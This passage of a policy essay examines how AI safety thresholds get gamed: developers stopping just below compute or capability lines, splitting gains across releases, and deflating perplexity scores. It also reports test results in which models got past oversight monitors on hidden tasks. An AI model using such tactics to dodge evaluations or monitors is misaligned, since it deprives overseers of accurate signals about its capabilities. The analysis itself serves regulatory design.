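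The two teams disagree about how much misreporting matters. Garicano and colleagues doubted that it was a major factor, and they still saw a weaker jump in one version of the payroll data. Their cost estimate also depends mainly on a shortage of firms well above 50, and less on the spike. But the pattern that Askenazy and colleagues found is hard to explain by careless counting, since a careless employer has no reason to miss exactly one person at 50 and exactly two at 51. Many firms that seemed to stop at 49 had probably crossed the line and declared otherwise. A cluster of AI models just below a rung could likewise include some whose developers held back and others whose developers reported a lower number.

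The United States charges manufacturers a "gas guzzler" tax on cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax rises in steps from $1,000 to $7,700 per car. Fuel-economy labels also create thresholds because they show whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.5 becomes a 30 on the label. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers tuned their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the lower tax or the better label. Going from 22.4 to 22.5 saves a driver about two gallons over 10,000 miles, if the rating is accurate, and saves the manufacturer $1,000 in tax on every car.

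The best historical parallel to a halt is the Washington Naval Treaty, which Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed in 1922. The treaty counted any warship of more than 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than eight inches, as a capital ship, except for aircraft carriers. The five powers agreed on national totals for capital ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building them for ten years. They set no limit on the number of cruisers below the line until 1930.

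Most cruisers built during the First World War were far smaller than 10,000 tons. In the 1920s all five powers began building cruisers of about that size with eight-inch guns, which naval historians call "treaty cruisers". American designers were so careful with weight that their first, the *Pensacola*, came out at about 9,100 tons. Japan and Italy declared 10,000 tons for ships that were well over it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff there discovered that she was over the limit. The treaty stopped most battleship building for a while, but navies treated its limit on cruisers as a target.

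### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest AI case involves chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on the department's scale of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a data rate of exactly 600.

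Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance and a data rate of 400. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, cutting the data rate from 900 to 400 for the Chinese version, the H800. Both chips were over the performance line, but they were legal because they did not meet the second condition.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate and added a measure of performance density (performance divided by chip area). Any chip with a total performance score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. Lower thresholds applied to weaker chips, depending on their density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below two of those thresholds.

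| Chip | Quantity that kept it legal | Line | Chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data rate between chips (GB per second) | 600 | 400 |
| H800 | Data rate between chips (GB per second) | 600 | 400 |
| H20 | Total processing performance | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| H20 | Performance density | 3.2 | about 2.9 |

Staying under the second set of lines required a much larger cut in capability. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing performance, while the A800 had been cut back only in how fast it could exchange data with other chips. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a model that is already trained.

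Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a line, she would control that chip the very next day. But the H20 stayed legal until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, as did any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The government changed course in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the line that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under.

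The government took a year to close the first gap and another eighteen months to close the second, and political bargaining then overtook both rules. Rewriting a numerical limit can block the next product, but it does little about products already sold. In December 2024, more than a year after the H800 ban, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### The compute lines in current law

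Several laws now set thresholds for AI models based on training compute. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also assess and reduce the model's risks. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. In both states, the heavier duties apply only when a developer's annual revenue passes $500 million, which creates a second threshold. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California still has to settle which companies its law should cover, and New York and Illinois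 have followed its model.

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has held a model just below any of these lines to avoid the duties. That isn't very reassuring, because developers have had little reason to avoid the lines. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, as Rijo reports, but the EU's duties for such models did not start until August 2025. Even now, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents costs a large developer little compared with the value of a better model. In the worked example, the cost of crossing might be 1 instead of 15. A line that triggered a halt would give developers a much stronger reason to stop short.

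### Why a dozen developers are too few

Kleven and Waseem had a million tax returns a year but could not reliably measure bunching at Pakistan's highest tax notches, because too few people earned that much. AI regulators would have only a few dozen models to study.

Suppose that, without any rule, developers would have trained 30 models between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, between one and two of them would fall just below the EU's line, between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. Chance alone would put three or more there about one time in six, and four or more about one time in twenty, so three models in that band would be weak evidence that developers were avoiding the line. These figures assume that each model's compute is known exactly. Outsiders often have to estimate it, and an error of a factor of two is enough to move a model across the band. There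 are far fewer models above 10^26.

The method has other weaknesses that more data would not fix. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that economists cannot use the amount of bunching to infer how strongly people respond to a rule unless they assume something about what the distribution would have looked like without it. That assumption would be shaky for AI, since the largest training runs keep growing and the whole distribution moves with them. Marx (2018) found in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* that standard estimates can also be wrong when the same actors' choices are linked from one period to the next. The usual method overestimated bunching when applied to charities. The same problem would arise with a developer that builds each model on the last.

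Better evidence would come from looking closely at single cases. Nvidia's case is clear without a distribution because the A100 and A800 are nearly the same chip with one number changed. For a model, the equivalent is to compare the planned training run with the actual one. If a developer had reserved enough computing time for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and ended it at 9.8 × 10^25, an investigator could ask why. The developer might have had a good reason, such as the model no longer improving, and internal messages from that week would probably show whether it did.

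An investigator could also compare the developer's figures with records kept by others, as Askenazy and colleagues did with payrolls. For training compute, these might be a cloud provider's bills or a data centre's electricity use. If a developer's models score 78%, 79% and 79% while the line is at 80%, and the next one scores 88% soon after the line moves to 90%, the earlier scores look deliberate. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute could be the equivalent of the very productive French firm with 49 employees. This is weak evidence, though, since better algorithms would have the same effect. Most of these checks depend on private records, so a regulator would need a legal right to see them.

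### Duties that rise by degrees

If the jump in cost causes the crowding, removing the jump is an obvious remedy. Pakistan did this for wage earners in 2008 by letting them choose between the old tax schedule and one in which only the rate on additional income rose. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching at the removed notches disappeared, as did the gap above them. There was slight bunching at some of the new kinks, but none of it was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the crowding, at least for taxpayers.

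In the worked example, suppose the charge is 0.5 for each unit above 100 instead of a single 15. A developer that wants to reach 108 now faces a charge of 4 and keeps 104, so it continues. At 130 the total charge is 15, as before, but no developer has a reason to stop at 100. A cruder version divides the charge into five jumps of 3, at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. Some developers would still stop just short of each jump, but none would hold back by more than 3 units. The gas guzzler tax has steps of this kind, and manufacturers still tune their cars to land just on the lower-tax side of them.

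Many duties on a trigger ladder vary in amount, so they could increase gradually with a model's score. On the invented ladder of hacking exercises, outside testers examine a model once it solves 40% of the exercises. The judge could instead require one more day of outside testing for each percentage point above 20%, and the developer would then gain almost nothing by stopping at 39%. Security spending, the frequency of reports and the delay before release could all work the same way.

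A halt is harder to make gradual. A developer's training compute could shrink as its scores rise, from its full budget at 60% to half at 70%, a twentieth at 79% and none at 80%. The final cut would then be small, and a one-point testing error near the line would change the budget by only 5% of the full amount. But a developer on half its budget still makes progress. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so this developer would be back at its old effective scale in about eight months. Its scores would keep rising toward 80%, but more slowly, which would give the judge more time.

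Gradual duties also let a developer continue as long as the next gain is worth more to it than the added burden. That is acceptable for fuel economy, because a few more inefficient cars do limited harm. People who want a halt think that beyond some level no added duty could make up for the danger. The rule therefore has to become an absolute limit somewhere, and developers will gather just below it. A buffer moves that limit further from the danger, but developers still have an incentive to stop just short of it.

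The shrinking budget would also make it harder for sceptics to sign a halt agreement. If the budget started to fall at 60%, a developer would lose a twentieth of its training compute at 61%, well before most sceptics would agree that there was anything to fear.

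## Splitting one gain into several small ones

A developer that stops short of a rung gives up the gains beyond it. Splitting lets the developer make the same total gain in steps that are each too small to trigger a response. This works if the judge compares each new model only with the one before, because each release then resets the baseline and earlier gains are no longer counted (a baseline reset).

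Suppose a full assessment, with outside experts and weeks of testing, is due when a model has four times the effective compute of the last one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model that uses 1.5 times as many operations as its predecessor, with algorithms 1.2 times as efficient, has 1.8 times the effective compute. Here is what happens if a developer makes six such releases in a row:

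| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 34.0 |

If the trigger compares each model with the previous release, no model comes close to the fourfold threshold, and the developer finishes with 34 times the effective compute and no full assessment. A cumulative trigger, which counts all change since the last full assessment, goes off at the third release, when effective compute has grown 5.8 times.

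A challenger in a territorial dispute can usually make itself safer by cutting thinner slices, but a developer gains nothing by doing so against a cumulative trigger. If each release brought a 1.1-fold gain, the assessment would fall due at the fifteenth release, when the total gain reaches 4.2-fold.

The developer in this example may not be trying to evade anything. Companies release often because customers want improvements and competitors keep shipping them, so a rule that resets its baseline can fail even when everyone follows it in good faith.

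### When companies test again

The first company frameworks set numerical triggers for re-testing. None of the three below still uses its original numbers.

| Company | First trigger | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or three months (2023) | A report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model (2026) |
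| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute (2023) | Tests of every new frontier model, and of smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, as an aim (2024) | Regular tests of its most powerful models, plus extra tests after an exceptional jump over earlier ones (2025) |

Anthropic originally meant its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from the danger. If a model could grow only fourfold between tests, it could not get from a clean result to the danger without another test in between. This works only if the developer counts that growth from the last test. In the worked example with a baseline reset, the developer uses up the sixfold buffer by the fourth release.

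The numbers proved hard to apply. In a review of its first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on rough predictions. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It gave a fair reason, that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. The new version kept a cumulative baseline, requiring a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed one, or when six months of improvements after training had accumulated.

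The baseline is weaker under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Between its regular Risk Reports, which cover all its released models, the company must publish an extra analysis in two cases. The first is when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish. An analysis in a system card, the document published with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, counts towards both comparisons, so each new card can move the baseline up to the model just released. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgement itself.

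Regular reports limit the damage, since splitting a gain doesn't postpone the next report. But when progress is faster, more growth happens between reports. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. At the doubled pace that its policy treats as a danger sign, it grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. Scheduled reports therefore need to be combined with a growth trigger, especially when progress speeds up.

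Anthropic briefly had a stricter rule. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Splitting a gain into small steps cannot get around a fixed baseline, because each later model is still compared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and two weeks later it adopted the new policy with its periodic reports.

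OpenAI's replacement, its 2025 framework, has a different gap. It covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers a smaller update only if the gain is unexpectedly large. After several small updates, another small gain is no longer unexpected. Google DeepMind's extra tests also used to depend on a jump over earlier models. Its current framework relies more on fixed alert thresholds, which a series of small gains should eventually reach, although the company can reset them. METR's December 2025 survey found that nine of twelve companies had committed to some timing or frequency for their tests.

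### Risk as a change since the last model

Companies now release models so often that they describe much of a new model's risk relative to a model they have already assessed. OpenAI published the safety document for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* and called its approach to safeguards "largely the same" as before.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, is a detailed example. For each kind of danger, it explains how the new model changes the assessment in Anthropic's last Risk Report, from August. Anthropic found "modest capability gains" on biological weapons over the two previous leading models, but concluded that Mythos 5.1 still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the higher threshold. It also concluded that the model stayed below the threshold for AI research for the same reasons as Mythos 5.

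Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Mythos 5 scored 159.46, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00, so both earlier scores fall inside it. At about 1.25 points per release, the gains would take eight or nine releases to add up to the width of that interval. This comparison overstates the uncertainty a little, because some of the error affects all the models alike and partly cancels out. Still, a judge who waits for a clear difference between consecutive models could wait a very long time while the total gain keeps growing.

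Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its results on chemical and biological risks "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same biological research plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the two exercises are comparable, the estimate grew 1.8-fold in seven weeks.

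In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new model's card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "the frog continues to boil". He agreed that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher biological threshold and thought it unlikely that this step had gone too far. But he objected that Anthropic had not stated what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and he doubted that its method would catch a dangerous step in advance.

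Anthropic does sometimes look further back, as when it compared Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out hidden tasks with that of Mythos Preview, from April. In one test, Mythos Preview got past the monitoring 15% of the time. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 did so 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Anthropic judged that the newer model was not significantly better at undermining oversight. The biological thresholds also describe a fixed level of ability, so Anthropic does not judge models only by their predecessors. But small steps can also mean less testing, since Anthropic may skip its most laborious checks for models that do not "push the frontier". These include uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

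Some gains never appear as a release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of how far a model could stand in for research staff, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models, but a reader who followed only the system cards would miss this gain.

In November, Anthropic gave two different answers in two days, using different baselines, about whether it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In the card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it amended its share prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold, given the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging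 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A halt ladder based only on individual models would have recorded no crossing.

### Deposits, mergers and bogs

Regulators in other fields have dealt with splitting for decades. American banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A depositor might try to avoid the report by depositing $6,000 twice, so a bank must add up all the deposits it knows one person has made on the same business day. A depositor could still deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report, an offence known as structuring.

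One defendant, Waldemar Ratzlaf, owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress dropped that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still show that a defendant meant to avoid the report.

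A ban on structuring can also penalize people who have done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the IRS had seized money, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. A similar ban would be hard to apply to AI developers, because a company that releases a model every few weeks can always say it does so to serve its customers.

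Merger law shows what happens when nobody tracks the combined effect of small deals. In 2001 the United States raised the size at which companies must notify the authorities of a merger in advance, from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among them. A long series of small purchases can make an industry as concentrated as one big merger, though Wollmann did not show that companies had split large mergers into small ones.

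American merger rules add together some purchases, such as assets bought from the same seller within 180 days. This stops a buyer from splitting one deal into two, but it doesn't cover a company that buys thirty clinics from thirty owners. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines say they may examine a whole series of acquisitions when a merger is part of one. This is a cumulative test, but it depends on the agencies finding out about the series.

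An EU directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland exempted projects below certain sizes, including peat extraction on less than 50 hectares and new forests of less than 70 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had set these limits without considering the projects' locations or combined effects. No peat project had ever been assessed, and Ireland did not dispute this, although machines had greatly intensified small-scale extraction and valuable bogs were disappearing. Several developers could also plant forests side by side without an assessment if each stayed under the limit.

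The court needed to find only that projects which together had significant effects could all escape, not that anyone had split a project on purpose. This suits AI better than a test of purpose, because a regulator can see that six models have added up to a 34-fold gain without knowing what the developer intended.

### One third of the original compute

Splitting can also happen across companies, since one developer may build on a model that another has trained. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

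Suppose a model took 9 units of compute to train, and six companies modify it in turn, each adding 2.7 units, or 30% of the original. Together they add 16.2 units, nearly twice the original, yet none of them crosses the limit. They could add even more if each company measured its work against the model it received, including all earlier modifications. Six steps of 30% would then bring the total to 4.8 times the original. The guidelines set the limit for a single modification and do not clearly provide for adding up modifications by different companies.

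The one-third limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the AI Act's own threshold of 10^25. A company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify such a model and stay under the limit.

The Commission counts training compute cumulatively for the original developer. It treats later training of a model by the same provider as part of one life cycle that begins with the first large training run, so a developer cannot restart the count by calling an update a new model. Training a new model from scratch does restart the count, but this matters less under this rule because the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an absolute amount. If a trigger were based on growth, restarting the count this way would defeat the rule.

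### Making the count cumulative

Developers can prevent this by comparing every new model directly with the last one that had a full assessment. Multiplying together the gains reported at each release would compound small errors. If each release is twice as capable as the last but the developer measures a gain of 1.8 times, the multiplied gains after six releases come to 34 times, while the true gain is 64 times. A direct comparison requires testers to keep the old model and run both models through the same tests, which must still be hard enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic stopped running some of its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores.

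The rule also has to define a full assessment, since only a full assessment may move the baseline. If a system card counts as one, the baseline moves with every release and the trigger is no longer cumulative. A full assessment also has to measure the model against the danger. If assessors only conclude that little has changed since the last one, small gains can still add up in steps of four without triggering a halt.

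It is also hard to decide which models to count together. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, Anthropic described the model as its most capable Sonnet so far, with a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnets, but noted that it did not advance the company's overall frontier because the Opus and Mythos models were stronger. Counting by family would require a full assessment of Sonnet 5, from which little might be learned. It would also make evasion easy if a developer can leave a family by choosing a new name. It seems better to count by developer, so that a new model of any name is compared with the developer's strongest model that has had a full assessment.

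Even then, one overall number may hide a large gain in one area. If a developer released a model that was six times better at hacking and no better at anything else, an average over many skills would barely move. Each dangerous ability would need its own count, which would mean more tests and more assessments. A small model tuned for a single purpose might then need an assessment when a larger general model did not.

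Someone also has to keep a running total of the small gains. Banks add up their customers' cash deposits, but in AI the developer usually keeps the total itself, and it decides which unreleased models to mention and which changes are significant. Outsiders can check its work if they get enough access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether it had done so. An outside body that kept the record continuously, including tests of unreleased models, would not have to wait for the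 developer to ask for a review.

Gains spread over several developers are the hardest to count. If six companies take turns at the front, each releasing a model with 1.8 times the effective compute of the current leader's, the frontier rises 34-fold. Yet each company's model seems to add little when compared with the best one already available. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis in its policy, and the argument may be accurate for every company that makes it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. That helps readers see the total risk but does not make anyone responsible for it.

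A shared ledger could measure gains from the last model, by any developer, that an outside judge had fully assessed. The company that next pushed the frontier past four times that level would owe a new assessment, even if it had contributed only the final 1.2-fold gain. Companies would complain, with some reason, about paying for their rivals' progress, and each would have an incentive to let another cross the threshold first. Splitting the cost among all the companies that had released models since the last assessment would weaken that incentive, but they would have to agree on how much each had added.

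## Gains that the measured quantity does not record

A cumulative trigger adds up only the gains that its proxy metric records. If a developer improves its models in some other way, the total stays the same. The landlord with the parking space gains in a way the limit does not measure, as Nvidia did with the H20's faster memory. This can happen without bad faith, because once a limit stops a company from spending more on one kind of improvement, its engineers and chips are free for the next best kind.

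The fullest public argument about this began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Within two weeks, critics described several ways for a model to improve without crossing such a limit.

### What perplexity measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In post-training, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Perplexity describes the model after pretraining only.

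To calculate it, testers take a text that was not in the training data and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, they note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If q is that probability and N is the number of tokens, then

loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its loss (also called log-perplexity) is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.2, so it is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.79 and a perplexity of 2.2. Because a lower loss is better, a limit on loss is a floor, and a developer complies by keeping its model's loss above it.

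### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the earliest model on the curve in Pachocki's (2026) *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token would rise from about 37% to about 50% between those two points.

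Pachocki argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, and that the later stages of training mostly harness existing intelligence. If so, a single measure of prediction could track general ability however much of the research AI does. He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

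Perplexity is linked to that danger. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down, which leaves a monitor less to read. In December, draganover collected further evidence for this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). But the OpenAI researchers also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows, so monitoring can get worse while perplexity stays the same.

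Pachocki himself named four weaknesses. Loss figures are hard to compare between companies, and they don't correspond to any particular ability that a developer could test for and guard against. They leave out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is hard to say how much a further drop of 0.01 matters.

### The same text cut into more pieces

Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, discussed the first weakness on the day the proposal appeared. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. One splits the passage into 130 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 170 and has a loss of 0.69 per token, which is inside Pachocki's window.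 A developer close to the limit could move away from it by switching to fewer, longer tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, added that the measured loss also depends on the choice of test text.

Several OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models in the example the same score. But Manheim was objecting to who had to raise the issue. If one company proposes a common rule and a naive reading of it puts a rival closer to the threshold, the rival has to explain why the rule needs changing.

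### Better models at the same loss

Progress after pretraining is a much bigger problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to the end of 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that part of the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of text.

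Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the rate of this kind of progress using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, from its release date and its perplexity after pretraining, corrected for differences in tokens. If two models have the same perplexity but came out a year apart, the formula predicts that the newer one will score 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

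If the same holds for the leading closed models, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that it does, especially if a limit made post-training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve. Companies would then move people and chips into those areas, which could raise the figure above 52%. But returns in those areas might shrink without better pretraining to build on, which would lower it. The release-date term in the formula also includes the effect of everything else that changed over those eighteen months, such as any growing habit of training models towards the benchmarks in the index.

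OpenAI measured its loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov also checked whether this mattered and got much the same answer on web pages, code and a mixed set, so the objection seems minor.

### What counts as gaming the number

On 2 December, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In this version, developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They noted that a company could make a model look worse than it is. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

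A company could also do this by degrees. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the company trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of 10^−92. Each would then have a loss of about 212, which adds 0.21 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score about 0.90, roughly the same as GPT-4o.

Auditors who read the training code and data would probably catch a company hiding its model's abilities, and they could also train the model briefly to bring those abilities out. Larsen and colleagues were more worried about changes that might have honest reasons. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, change how it splits text into tokens, or use data that worsens perplexity in a way further training cannot easily undo. Even an auditor who understood exactly what the company had done might not know whether to call it gaming.

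Loss can also rise without any manipulation while a model improves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that picks the right answer to eight, always with 60% confidence, has a loss of 0.59. A model that gets nine right with 99% confidence, but gives the right answer to the tenth a chance of only one in a thousand, has a loss of 0.70, although it makes half as many mistakes.

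In the comments under Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a developer cares about. Manheim agreed that a developer could do this on a known dataset, but thought that most other plausible metrics were easier to game. That seems right, since a company that writes its own safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, has far more freedom than one that must report a loss on a text someone else chose.

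### Overhang

A limit on trained models does not stop research into how to train better ones. Larsen and colleagues warned that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from fully using. This creates an overhang, a store of unused progress that a developer can quickly put to use once the limit ends or somebody breaks it. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

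Going roughly by Ivanov's figures, a closed developer would normally gain 13.3 index points a year, and a one-year freeze on perplexity would cut that to 6.9. When the freeze ends, the developer is 6.4 points behind where it would have been, but it has a year's worth of unused methods and probably more chips. If it makes up the difference in three months, on top of its usual gain of 3.3 points, it gains 9.7 points in one quarter, about three times the normal pace. Fifteen months after the freeze began, it is where it would have been without the freeze.

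The value of such a freeze depends on what happened during the year. If researchers used the year to build better monitors, they had those monitors earlier relative to the models that needed monitoring. If little changed, the judge faces a sudden jump instead of a steady climb, with less time to react between tests. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that loosening the limit gradually could avoid the jump. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. For example, a company that must keep its chips away from research can quickly move them back, and a company that must delay releasing a model still has the model.

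Their remedy is to limit progress on pretraining algorithms as well. An auditor cannot count ideas, but testing most ideas about training takes large experiments, and an auditor can measure the computer time they use. Larsen and Dean (2026) had proposed something similar two weeks earlier in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year.

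A limit on research computing covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and algorithm research, so it leaves fewer ways to make gains that go unmeasured. Its weak point would be labeling, because a company could label an experiment as safety research when it also improves the next model, and many experiments really do both. The limit would also miss gains from ideas that need few chips.

Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good if a reasonable third party acted as judge, though Pachocki's proposal did not name one. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and companies to improve the rule over time. They see its failure to measure post-training gains as a reason to add more limits rather than reject this one. But they think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman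 AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

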